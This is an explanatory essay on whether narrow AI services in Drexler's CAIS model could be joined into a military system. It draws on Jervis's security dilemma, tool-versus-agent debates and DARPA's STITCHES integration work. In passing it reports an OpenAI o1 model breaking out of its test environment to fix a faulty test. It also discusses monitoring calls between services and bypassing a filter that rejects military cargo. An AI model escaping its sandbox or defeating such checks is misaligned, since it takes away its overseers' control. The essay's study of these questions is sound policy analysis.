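# Could narrow AI services be recombined into a military system?

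## AI services, unified agents and the security dilemma

Developers can build advanced AI as a collection of separate services, each doing a limited kind of work on request, or as a single system that pursues broad goals across every kind of work. Some researchers favour the collection, mainly because they expect it to be easier to control. A country that automates its economy with route planners and design software might also alarm its rivals less than one that builds a single all-purpose system. But every modern armed force needs design, logistics, cyber work and planning, and a government with AI services for all of them could try to combine them into a military system.

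### One state, two ways to automate

Suppose state A decides to automate its merchant shipping, factory design, computer network defence and economic planning. Its rival, state B, watches from outside.

Suppose first that A acquires four AI services, each an AI system offered for a bounded kind of task. The shipping service takes data on cargoes, port conditions and vessel positions and returns a schedule. The design service turns a product specification into a plant layout and a list of machine tools. The network service looks for weaknesses in A's computers and drafts repairs. The planning service forecasts shortages and recommends where steel, power and labour should go. Officials read the results and decide what to do.

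Suppose that A hands all four jobs to a unified agent, a single AI system that pursues broad goals of its own across many kinds of task. Officials tell it to keep the economy growing and the networks safe. The agent works out that a port needs new cranes, designs the factory to make them, reroutes ships in the meantime and revises the plan when something fails. It carries its goal from one task to the next, whether that goal came from officials or took shape during training. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes a similar "unified entity" that learns, acts and pursues goals.

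Software companies use the word "agent" for almost any program that takes several steps without supervision. A program that spends a week booking berths at a port and then reports back is an agent in this sense, but it still counts as an AI service because its task is bounded.

The American engineer Eric Drexler worked out the first design at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He called his model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. Its central claim is that general capability can come from many coordinated services, including the service of developing new services, with no single agent at the centre. CAIS can include agents, which Drexler treats as one class of product among others. His examples of services that developers would probably build as distinct systems include aircraft design, computer hacking and military strategy,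 as well as translation and theorem proving. Each of these would use narrower services, and some services would only coordinate others.

That last feature matters for the counterargument. Recomposition means joining services built for separate purposes into a system with a new purpose, and CAIS handles any complicated task by joining services. The usual tool is an orchestrator, software that splits a goal into tasks, sends each to a service and combines the results. The orchestrator, the shared data and the connections between services make up the integration layer. If A's officials ask an orchestrator for twice as many harbour cranes, it sends work to the design, planning and shipping services. A request for twice as many military drones, delivered to the border, could follow much the same route.

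### What keeps a service narrow

A service is narrow by training if its model lacks the ability to do other tasks, and narrow by permission if the model could do them but its interface, rules or contract don't allow it.

In 2019 it was natural to imagine AI services as specialised, separately trained systems. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, reads Drexler's report as suggesting that developers would train a new model for each task in the economy, using as little computing as the task allowed. That approach becomes very wasteful when a model needs around 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations of training to perform adequately. Developers turned instead to foundation models, large models trained once on general material and then adapted to particular jobs with little extra computing. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs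 + 4 years* (2023), Drexler conceded that he had envisioned specialised systems, whereas a single general technology now translated, answered medical questions and wrote code. He thought his picture of AI as services still held, because developers fit general models to particular roles through further training and prompts, the written instructions that set a model's task.

A's shipping service and network service may be one model given two sets of instructions. If A's engineers had trained the shipping model only on routes and cargoes, they would need new data and another training run to make it do anything else. If the model is restricted only by its instructions or the supplier's contract, they just need to change those. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from one field, is an intermediate case because it can make a model better at shipping tasks without erasing what it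 already knew about computer code. B may be unable to tell which case it faces from a product labelled "route planner".

Readers of the 2023 essay argued about whether sharing a model turns separate services back into one agent. One commenter held that copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had the same memories, largely the same values and no internal factions, and so were closer to a single agent than anyone would have expected from Drexler's report. The essay's author replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service, which did not plot or coordinate with its copies towards long-term goals. On the definitions used above, the author has the stronger case, because a unified agent needs a goal that persists across tasks as well as the shared abilities that a shared model supplies. The commenter also pointed out that an upgrade to the model reaches every copy. This matters for recomposition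 because, if A's four services run on one model, A's engineers can add a military skill to all four at once.

### Jervis's dilemma

B would have no reason to worry about any of this if states could take each other's good intentions for granted. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of why they cannot. His paper *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes the security dilemma as a situation in which one state's efforts to be safer make others feel less safe. Bars on a householder's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended. Even sincere good intentions can reassure other states only partly, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

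Two variables determine how severe the dilemma becomes. One is the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis divides this into questions of money and timing. If a dollar spent on defence more than offsets a dollar spent on attacking forces, states can probably avoid an arms race. If striking first is better than waiting, any crisis may turn into a war.

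The other variable is whether outsiders can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. His clearest example is nuclear weapons. A land-based missile can retaliate against cities, but it can also destroy the other side's missiles in a surprise attack, so it is hard to infer its owner's intentions. Missiles on submarines are of little use against other submarines. When both sides rely on them, each can build more without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

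Together the two variables give four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but states can often make themselves safe without gravely endangering each other |
| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; an attacker's build-up gives warning | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves openly and attack gains little |

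The top left is the worst because each problem makes the other more dangerous. A state that wants only to keep what it has must buy the same weapons as an aggressor, so the purchase doesn't reassure its neighbours. They also cannot safely wait for better evidence, since whoever moves first may win before the other side has mobilised. If defence were strong, they could tolerate the ambiguity for a while. Jervis found no pure case, but thought Europe before 1914 came close. Leaders there believed that attack had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. They were wrong about attack, as trenches and machine guns soon showed, but their belief still drove the arms races and the rush to mobilise. B's beliefs about A's AI could matter in the same way, even if they are wrong.

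He thinks most of history looks more like the top right. Fortifications favour the defender, but the armies behind them can also advance. A rival cannot infer much from the kinds of weapons a state buys, but it can still learn something from how much the state spends.

Time matters too, because states that a surprise attack cannot destroy have a margin for error. Jervis contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, which could wait for an aggressor to reveal himself, with Austria, which would by then have been in grave danger. For AI services, much of that margin lies in the conversion time, the time from a decision to militarise civilian services to a usable military system. B can watch and respond as evidence comes in if A would need three years, but if A would need only a weekend, B has to plan around what A could do, because evidence of what A is doing may come too late.

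### Civilian and military

B's problem differs from the one in the table. Jervis was mostly concerned with whether armed forces' weapons and plans were for defence or attack. A's four services are civilian, and B wants to know whether they will stay that way. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology.

The distinction between military and civilian technology is not the same as the one between offensive and defensive technology. Early-warning systems and hardened missile sites are plainly military, yet Jervis classes them as purely defensive. A railway is civilian infrastructure, but it can carry an invading army. Jervis reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, a British line would give Britain a considerable defensive advantage,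 and a Russian line would give Russia a considerable offensive one. If both countries built, the advantages might cancel out and Britain would have lost only the money it spent. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it omits the possibility that neither side would build.

The Seistan railway is a useful but imperfect precedent for A's shipping service. Everyone could see where the track went, but B may know that the shipping service exists without knowing what else its model can do or what other services it is connected to. B therefore has to work out whether A has a military programme at all before it can ask whether that programme is defensive. A's network service raises both problems, because the skills A uses to find weaknesses in its own computers can also be used to find them in someone else's.

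Drexler also draws on Jervis. *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) argues that advanced AI could move great powers from Jervis's most dangerous situation towards his most stable one, because AI-assisted verification could separate defensive from offensive forces and AI-designed defences could protect a country without threatening its neighbours. This would help with forces a state has already declared, but it would do less about a civilian economy that can produce undeclared ones, unless verification also covered the AI services and their connections.

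### Two fears

B could fear A's AI for two reasons, and conflating them causes much confusion. The AI might escape A's control and do damage that nobody in A wanted, or A might keep full control of the AI and deliberately use it against B.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that loses control of a powerful AI endangers everyone, while a state that succeeds in controlling one directly threatens the survival of its peers. In either case, rivals may threaten sabotage, from covert interference with a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. A rival may therefore act in much the same way whichever danger it fears, and the state developing the AI could easily misread the reason.

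The two problems need different remedies, however. Neither government wants an AI to escape, so B might welcome A's progress on safety. Their interests conflict over deliberate use, and better control can make that problem worse, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants is also a more dependable weapon. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, draws a similar distinction. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), which summarises his remarks, lists "wonder weapons" and "artificial entities with agency" as separate problems and includes his warning that progress on one problem may undermine progress on another.

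With a unified agent, the fear that it will escape control and the fear that its owner will use it against rivals tend to rise together. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, argues that such a system would bring a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its owner would be most likely to lose control of it. Separate services could reduce the first fear without reducing the second. If A's four services have no goals that carry over from one task to the next, B has less reason to worry about an escape, but still knows no more about what A's government might do with them. Drexler acknowledged in the preface to his 2019 report that his approach makes the choices of AI systems look relatively tractable and draws attention to what humans might choose to do with the systems' capabilities. The recomposition argument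 is about those human choices, so it would hold even if no AI ever escaped control.

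## Why separate services might worry a rival less

If B learns that A is building a unified agent to run its economy, B has to consider that A may be counting on the agent to settle their rivalry for good. In his 2019 report, Drexler discusses a scenario common in writing about superintelligence, in which one very powerful agent takes control of the world and runs it according to human values. He objects that this would be hard to attempt, openly or in secret, "without provoking effective, preemptive opposition from powerful actors". A set of route planners and design tools looks more like industrial modernisation than a bid for control of the world.

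Turning that intuition into an argument requires four premises: A's services have no reason of their own to seek power, A's leaders still make the strategic decisions, the system can be inspected, and narrow services are expensive to convert to military use. The first three come from Drexler, though he was mostly writing about whether people could control advanced AI, and a rival government has other concerns. The fourth comes from Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), which studies how states might distinguish civilian from military uses of foundation models.

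### Bounded tasks

The worry about power-seeking machines begins with the observation that even a modest goal can justify an extreme plan. In an example Drexler recalls from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess could benefit from converting every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point and called it instrumental convergence. Whatever its final goal, an agent will usually do better if it survives, keeps its goals intact, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources.

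Drexler answers that Bostrom's argument applies only to agents whose final goals concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating. Making it more intelligent doesn't widen that goal, and seizing a data centre would not help it finish the sentence. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and Drexler points out that this must include small goals, such as finishing one job on time and within budget. Commercial pressure also helps, because developers who train a system for efficiency penalise it for spending effort on anything except its task.

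If this is right, and A's engineers really do keep the tasks bounded, B has less reason to fear that A's shipping service will escape A's control and start acquiring ports. But it hardly reduces B's reason to fear that A will deliberately use the service for war. Planning the resupply of four divisions by Friday, within a budget, is also a bounded task, and a general staff would be happy with a service that did only that.

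Drexler also accepts that the same five aims can appear across a whole economy without any agent pursuing them. Firms get resources by selling useful services, competition improves technology, and security software protects other software from tampering. He calls these tendencies tropisms, a biologist's word for movements like a plant's growth towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. This distinction matters a great deal for whether A can control its AI, but less to B, which will see A's wealth and technology grow either way. Some service-providing systems do not avoid their own destruction, but Drexler's example is a missile, which could still worry B.

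### People keep the strategic decisions

Drexler expects competition to push some decisions to machines. Software already beats people at guiding missiles and trading shares, where a fraction of a second counts, and a force that refuses to automate such decisions may lose. In strategy, he argues, quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can choose among them without losing much time. A plan can also be made slowly and carried out fast. American planners have revised nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. Senior officials also have a reason to keep their authority, since handing it over brings growing risks and shrinking benefits.

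B benefits somewhat if people in A's capital decide on war and peace, because B can threaten them, bargain with them and telephone them in a crisis. B may not know how to deter an AI agent with goals of its own. Leaving these decisions to people therefore answers the fear that an AI will escape control, and reduces the danger that a machine starts a war nobody wanted.

But A's leaders are the people whose intentions B doubts. Human control over America's nuclear arsenal doesn't make it harmless to the countries it is aimed at. Drexler's version of human control can also be loose. He allows that a leader under time pressure might scan a menu and make "a quick, gut choice", and that a strategy people have approved could give the system wide latitude in extraordinary circumstances. B would find it hard to distinguish a plan with that much latitude from a war plan that A had delegated to software.

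### Parts that engineers can inspect

Nobody can read most neural networks the way a programmer reads code. Drexler argues that engineers can still know a good deal about a system made of such networks, because they control what enters and leaves each part. A component cannot pass on information it never had. A system given only physics and no exposure to language cannot deduce the text of a Wikipedia article, however capable it is. He adds that skills far from a system's task will be "reliably absent", so a translation system, for example, would not be able to steer vehicles.

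The connections between parts are also informative because each component in CAIS has a known function, which gives natural places to test and watch. His best example is a system that organises food production. It would be expected to call on services for cooking and delivery, but a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins that could be delivered in food should raise an alarm, even if no engineer understands how any of the services works inside.

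The claim that a narrow service lacks skills outside its task is less reliable than it used to be. It holds for a model trained on one kind of data, but if A's shipping service runs on a foundation model, it may also write code and explain chemistry. Monitoring the calls between services still works, but A does the monitoring. A's engineers would notice if the orchestrator started sending the design service requests for warheads, but if their government had ordered the warheads, they would already know. Monitoring therefore directly addresses B's fear that the system could escape A's control, but it addresses the fear of deliberate use only if A gives B access to the records.

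Hickey's paper suggests why A might refuse. It borrows a framework from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who consider how easily a technology's military uses can be distinguished from its civilian ones and how deeply the technology is integrated into both sectors. When integration is deep, an inspector checking the civilian side is more likely to see military weaknesses too. Technologies that are both deeply integrated and hard to distinguish are the hardest to monitor, and Hickey places foundation models close to this category. If A's army and merchant fleet rely on the same scheduling model, opening the fleet's records to B may expose the army's supply problems.

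### What it costs to repurpose a narrow model

Only the last premise bears directly on deliberate use. If A's models can do only their civilian jobs, A has to spend time and money before it can use them for anything else, which can reassure B somewhat.

Hickey calls this expense the cost of conversion. It includes research for the military application, joining the model to military hardware, testing it in military conditions and making it work with existing defence systems. Higher costs make civilian and military uses easier to tell apart. Narrow systems have an advantage here. The limited knowledge of the AI in a self-driving car limits the harm anyone can do with it, while a foundation model can apply its abilities in other fields. In Hickey's examples, a model for customer support could analyse intelligence, one for medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage, and one fine-tuned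 for commercial logistics could manage military supplies.

The paper's best example of a narrow system reassuring a rival is itself a weapon, the American Aegis missile defence system, which can intercept short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against longer-range ones. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported an Aegis deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because the system would not be very effective against Russian missiles. The United States could therefore use the deployment to signal that it was worried about Iran. Hickey suggests that a foundation model able to predict the path of a medium-range missile might generalise to longer-range ones, which would weaken the signal.

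Aegis shows that a rival can find a limited system reassuring, but it is weaker evidence about software. Hickey acknowledges that longer-range operations would probably have required changes to the hardware, and the Russians could reason about an interceptor's range without knowing anything about the code. Hickey rates the distinguishability of hardware as high, software as medium, computing power as low to medium, training data as low and algorithms as very low. Most of what makes up an AI service therefore rates low, and B would learn less by looking at it than by looking at hardware.

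This premise has two further limits. First, it applies to services that are narrow by training, but much less to those that are narrow by permission, since A can rewrite its own permissions. Second, narrowness restricts which tasks a model can perform, but not whom it performs them for. A model that can only plan routes can plan them for artillery shells as well as for grain, so logistics services may need little conversion for military use.

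Hickey does see some ways foundation models could help B. An inspector would know where to look, because fine-tuning data reveals more about a model's purpose than the vast general data it first learned from. B's analysts could also use foundation models to sift evidence about what A is doing. Hickey is unsure whether this outweighs the extra ambiguity, partly because the same models make false information easier to produce.

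### Would the services stay separate?

All of this assumes that A's services remain services rather than become agents, which critics of Drexler's approach have long doubted. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen considers "tool AIs", which only give information and leave people to approve and carry out every action. Branwen argues that agents will outperform them in two ways.

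Speed is one reason to remove people from decisions. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the slowest step limits how much a process can gain from improvements to the others. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall pace. If approval takes up a tenth, the most the pace can increase is tenfold. As the software improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so an employer or an air force has more reason to remove them. Branwen pointed to the United States Air Force's difficulty in finding enough pilots to oversee its drones, and to signs that operational pressure was turning human control into a formality.

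A system that can act can also be more intelligent than a tool, because it can choose which data to learn from, run experiments, look things up and decide how long to think. Branwen offers a short proof that such an agent can't do worse than a tool, because it can always choose to act as one and only report its findings. Branwen acknowledges that the proof depends on the agent having enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

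This is a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every action, but a weaker one against AI services, which can act without approval as long as their tasks are bounded. A drone that flies a set patrol and chooses how to avoid a storm has no goal that lasts beyond the patrol. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler at length, raised a harder objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argued that the more powerful each service becomes, the harder it is to ensure that it is safe on its own, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo thought AI services were a good model of the early steps towards general AI but a worse model of the period that worried him most.

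Other writers think a tool may turn into an agent even if nobody sets out to build one. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post from the same debate, imagines an owner asking a tool for the best plan given the owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, and may be the most capable of them, so the best plan may well be to let the tool run things. This is a problem for Drexler's picture of leaders choosing from a menu, because one of the excellent options may be to let the tool choose instead. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training models to be effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not their engineers want this. Its example is an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

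Drexler replies that customers want tasks done, from designing a spacecraft to disarming an opponent, and that military and economic competition reward whoever gets them done. If coordinated services can handle the full range of tasks, he argues, an agent with open-ended goals adds danger but nothing a customer would pay for. In his 2026 essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that events have supported his view, since systems with many components have become dominant and most of what the industry calls "agentic" is a way of organising work on particular tasks.

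His argument about what most customers need is the stronger one. But the 2019 report grants that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that advanced services would make such agents easier to build, and that someone probably will build them unless others actively prevent it. By 2023 he thought that language models might have brought general agents closer than he had expected. A can reverse its present choice of architecture, so B would have to consider what A might build if it were losing a war and every minute of human deliberation put it at a disadvantage.

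### What Drexler concedes

Even if the services stay separate and nobody builds a unified agent, Drexler offers B little reassurance. One section of his report is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". He writes that AI services are neutral in their possible uses and could empower bad actors in ways both expected and not yet imagined, though services could also detect bad actors and defend against them. He also observes that one person's service may be another's threat, and he lists military security among the things it may threaten.

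A later section discusses six "superpowers" that Bostrom said might let an AI shape the world: amplifying its own intelligence, economic production, developing technology, strategic planning, hacking and social manipulation. Drexler agrees that a large enough lead in tasks like these could be decisive. A's four services already cover much of the list. The shipping and planning services help with production, the design service develops technology, and the network service could hack. The planning service currently forecasts steel shortages, but that work is fairly close to strategic planning.

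Drexler objects to the word "superpower". By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined, so at most one agent can hold each superpower at a time. Drexler proposes "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards, whoever else has it. Suppose country A has a design service that can produce plans for a new warship in an afternoon. That is a supercapability even if country B has a similar service, but in that case neither country has a superpower. A may have a superpower if it gets the service five years before anyone else and can build the ships.

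This distinction helps the reassurance argument because B need not fear A's services merely for being highly capable. It also hurts the argument, because B should fear a gap between the two countries, and separate services can open one just as an agent can. Drexler's model includes services that develop better services, and he thinks automated AI research could put the leader far ahead of the second-placed contender. He generally expects research capacity to be spread widely, but allows that fast progress with proprietary tools could concentrate it. B's confidence then depends on whether it can keep up, which A's choice of architecture doesn't determine.

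The 2019 report mentions the security dilemma by name. Drexler describes the offensive potential of supposedly defensive systems as a leading strategic problem, and imagines using advanced AI to build security services that really are defensive and impartial. Designers would simulate contests in which attackers had the advantage in quality but defenders had an overwhelming advantage in quantity, then deploy well-resourced defences before anyone needed them. Surveillance would put an upper limit on what any untrusted actor could be preparing. But Drexler explicitly sets aside "thorny" questions about people's perceptions, preferences and objectives, which are most of the problem for B.

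### Abundance and verification

Drexler took up those questions later, and his answer relies on more than the architecture. The 2026 essay describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". On this view, AI is a growing capacity to design, produce and deploy things, and people can steer it by dividing work into bounded tasks with budgets and reviews, much as they organise a space programme. This matters to B because A can't make credible promises about what its AI will do unless A can control it. But A could also use that control to direct its AI against B.

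B might worry less if A's aims changed and if B could check more. Drexler argues that fighting over shares makes less sense when the total is about to grow enormously. He imagines resources growing a thousandfold and compares getting 50% of them with getting 90%. Suppose today's total is 1 and A holds half of it. Cooperation would give A 500, while a bid for dominance would give it 900 if it worked and leave it with 0.5 if it failed. If A valued every extra unit equally, the gamble would be worth taking at any chance of success above about 56%. Drexler assumes instead that the value of resources grows with their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth as much as the last. A would then need at least about a 92% chance.

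Drexler's 2025 essay, *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, explains why no government should believe it has odds like that. New algorithms keep upsetting forecasts based on computing power. States don't know what their rivals have built or stolen, and secrecy keeps analysts from knowing everything their own side knows. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. Certainty about who was winning would also be dangerous, because a nuclear power convinced it was losing might take extreme measures, such as high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck data centres without directly killing anyone. It would have much the same motive whether the winner's AI was one agent or ten thousand services.

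The weak point in the arithmetic is that states value resources for more than consumption. If A ends up with 900 and B with 100, B is a hundred times richer than the whole world is today but may still be unable to defend itself. Drexler acknowledges this in the 2026 essay, writing that abundance addresses motivation but "doesn't address security". He thinks states also need working defences and ways to verify that nobody is poised to strike if they are to escape the security dilemma permanently. Verification would rely on arrangements that disclose some facts while protecting others.

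He offers an order in which the necessary technologies should arrive. Provably secure software comes first and makes trustworthy verification possible. Great productive capacity follows, and the mass deployment of defensive systems comes last because it depends on everything else. It is reassuring that verification comes before mass production. But there would be an interval in which A could produce weapons in vast quantities while B, without its new defences in place, relied on verification that A had agreed to. The 2025 essay accepts that states may go on competing for arms for some time before they turn to defence.

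### Tool AI and national security

The most prominent recent proposal for limited AI, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), argues that governments should prevent the development of AI that is at once smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose, and should instead build "Tool AI" that people can control. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. His main concern is that AI will escape human control, rather than that it will worry a rival. He argues that if the present race continues, "AI itself" will inevitably win, rather than either of the competing countries.

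Aguirre claims that turning away from general AI would strengthen national security rather than compromise it. This claim is about the safety of the country that exercises restraint. A could accept it completely, and build excellent tools for its shipyards and cyber defenders, without giving B any reason to feel safer. His later essays, *A Better Path for AI*, combine purpose-built tools with limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation, as he explained on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Those measures could give B something to check, which the tools alone would not.

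## How separate services are connected into one system

Purpose-built tools can reassure B only while they stay separate, and A's engineers have ordinary commercial reasons to connect them. For example, a port wastes fewer berths if its shipping service has the factory's production schedule. Linking services for trade also completes part of the work an army would need to do to combine them.

### From four services to one system

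Suppose A's government wants to keep sixty drones flying along the border for a month, using the shipping, design, network and planning services it already has. Its engineers start with mismatched data formats, such as the shipping service counting containers while the planning service counts tonnes. These are easy to fix, but differences in meaning take longer. If "available" means "in the warehouse" in one set of records and "not yet promised to anyone" in another, the combined system will send the same batteries to two units.

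The engineers then connect the interfaces, the points where one program can send another a request and get an answer. A service that only shows its results on a screen needs a new interface. To connect other services, the engineers need passwords, permissions and enough computing power for the extra traffic. A service that is narrow by permission may have a filter that rejects military cargo, and the engineers would have to remove or bypass that filter.

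The services also need a shared, constantly updated record of where everything is and how certain each report is. Without one, the planning service may send fuel over a bridge that the shipping service has already marked as destroyed. Keeping the record accurate is difficult because two reports of a lorry on the same road may describe one lorry or two.

The engineers can now add an orchestrator. It queries the planning service for the number of drones and batteries A will lose in a month, requests a battery mount from the design service that A's factories can make with their existing machines, and sends both results to the shipping service. Meanwhile, the network service checks the links between the other services for weaknesses.

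The last step is to feed results back. If a convoy arrives late or the new mount cracks, the shared picture changes and the orchestrator requests a new plan. An army needs this step even more than a business does, because an enemy will be trying to disrupt every plan A makes. A still has to find the drones, the sensors and the people who know how to use them, but its four civilian services now work on one military task.

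### Why Drexler's services have to be joinable

In his Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) model, Drexler also starts with a desired behaviour and asks which combination of specialised services could produce it. Software engineers routinely work this way. They give a component a stable interface so that other programs can use it without depending on its inner workings. They like this partly because it allows reuse, including uses that the component's author never considered.

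He models broad ability on a large organisation. A chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. They train separately and rarely need one another's knowledge, and whoever coordinates them needs only a little of what each knows. If AI services divide up in the same way, A can run its drones with good specialist services, some of which it already has, and a competent coordinator, without having to build a military genius.

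Even a single network can divide its work this way. Drexler describes a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small "experts" chosen from thousands. The experts started with the same design but developed different, rather peculiar specialities during training.

A coordinator with millions of services to choose from also has to find the right one. Drexler suggests describing each task and service by a vector, which is a list of numbers, and training these descriptions so that similar things get similar vectors. Software can then compare a task with a service by scaling both vectors to length 1, multiplying the entries in the same positions and adding the results. A total near 1 means a close match, and a total near 0 means they have little in common.

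In an invented example, each vector has three entries, for route planning, urgency and military content. A grain-shipping service might have the vector (0.80, 0.60, 0), and a request to move artillery shells might have (0.80, 0.50, 0.33). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 0.64 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.94, so the grain service would rank high among the candidates for moving shells. Real vectors have tens to thousands of entries. Drexler cites a search method that could find a hundred near matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, on one processor.

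If no service fits the task, the nearest one may be a good candidate for fine-tuning. Otherwise, the system can use services that build new services, though this costs more and takes longer. Drexler presents this flexibility as a benefit, and observes that training a service for a task in one context also trains it for similar tasks "wherever they may arise". This is nearly the same as the recomposition argument. His list of what a vector might record includes the kind of task, the subject, the form of the output and limits on speed or size, but not who is asking. A could add an entry for the customer and a rule that uses it, but could also delete them.

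A can't remove this property and keep the benefits of CAIS, because the general capability is supposed to come from combining services in ways their builders didn't plan. But a close match is only a starting point for A. For example, the grain service may rank first for artillery shells but have no data on what happens to convoys under fire.

### Links and hubs

The number of links A has to build depends heavily on how it arranges them. Linking each of *n* systems directly to every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 6 for A's four services and 190 for twenty systems. Connecting all twenty to a common hub takes only 20. Adding a twenty-first system takes 20 more links without the hub and one more with it.

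A hub has drawbacks that a count of connections leaves out. Every system's owner has to accept the hub's data format, which may drop details that two particular systems need to share. An enemy who disables the hub also cuts all the connections at once. Armed forces keep equipment for decades, so much of it is older than any format they might now agree on.

Direct links look impractical mainly because engineers have had to write each one by hand. If each link takes an engineer two months, 190 links take almost 32 years of labour, compared with a little over three years for the hub. If AI cut the work on each link by nine-tenths, A could build all 190 direct links with about as much labour as the hub needed without AI. A could also start before the owners of the twenty systems had agreed on a standard.

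### Ten steps in a row

Small differences in the reliability of each service become large differences in the reliability of the connected system. If an operation has ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and failures are independent, all ten succeed with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. At 99% per step, the probability is about 90%.

Steps are independent if a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. Independence is doubtful if A's services share a model or a map, because one error in the map may cause several steps to fail together. At the same failure rate per step, this raises the chance that every step works, because the failures are concentrated in fewer operations. With a 5% failure rate at each of ten steps, that chance can range from 50%, if no two failures occur in the same operation, to 95%, if all the failures occur in the same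 operations. The 60% figure, which assumes independence, is near the bottom of that range.

However, shared errors are harder to catch, because a checker that uses the same faulty map will approve the result. The 95% figure may also be too high if A measured it in tests with clean data and nobody trying to interfere.

Checking and retrying can help as much as improving the services. If a checker detects every failure and the service retries once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The table also shows two less perfect cases. Retries succeed 95% of the time, except when a retry can't fix the cause of the failure.

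| How A runs each step | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 95% | 60% |
| One attempt by a better service | 99% | 90% |
| Checker catches every failure, one retry | 99.75% | 98% |
| Checker catches four failures in five, one retry | 98.8% | 89% |
| Checker catches every failure, but a retry can't fix half of them | 97.4% | 77% |

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* recommends a similar arrangement for safety, in which several systems propose competing plans and others criticise and monitor them, so that trusting the result doesn't require every component to be reliable. A general staff could use the same arrangement to get reliable war plans from services that aren't individually reliable.

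But a retry takes time and requires remaining resources. An air defence battery can't retry after firing its last interceptor at a decoy, whereas A's planning service can redo a steel forecast overnight.

### Mosaic warfare and STITCHES

The American armed forces have worked for years on connecting separate systems, with equipment that is harder to connect than A's. In a strategy that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, calls mosaic warfare, commanders assemble a force from many separate pieces as they need them. In a conventional force, a radar, command post and missile may form a fixed "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. DARPA wants commanders to be able to choose from all the available sensors and weapons, including those of other military branches, and calls the result a "kill web".

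DARPA's System of Systems Integration Technology and Experimentation programme aimed to connect new technology to existing aircraft faster and more cheaply than a capable rival could counter it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Investigating Novel Air Superiority Architectures*. The programme produced a software tool, STITCHES (System-of-systems Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems). STITCHES generates the code that lets two existing systems exchange data, without altering either or forcing both to adopt a common format.

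The consultancy Deloitte describes STITCHES as essentially a library of technical standards and translations. Defense Daily reported that Preston Dunlap, then the Air Force's chief architect, compared it to Google Translate, except that the translation between two formats is needed only once. STITCHES thus makes direct links less work to build, but it doesn't remove the need for them as a common standard would.

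Lockheed Martin and DARPA first tried connecting separate systems in the air. Their flight test linked a ground station, a flying test bed, a C-12 transport aircraft and a flight test aircraft, according to C4ISRNET's *Is the Google Translate of sensor systems coming* (2018). Military Embedded Systems reported that the programme also connected cockpit simulators on the ground to aircraft in flight, and linked the F-35 fighter's type of radar to software that recognises targets.

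A larger demonstration, from 31 August to 4 September 2020, involved live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries. DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes a scenario in which an air commander had to stop incoming cruise missiles. A decision aid called ACK analysed thousands of options and recommended a combination of forces and a plan for commanding them. It then sent the selected plan to an incident-management program and a fire-control system, whose automated messages scrambled fighters and led to the missiles' interception. ACK was similar to an orchestrator in A's drone project, while STITCHES supplied the formats and interfaces and handled communication between the machines. DARPA's staff also got the software approved and running on a secure network within days.

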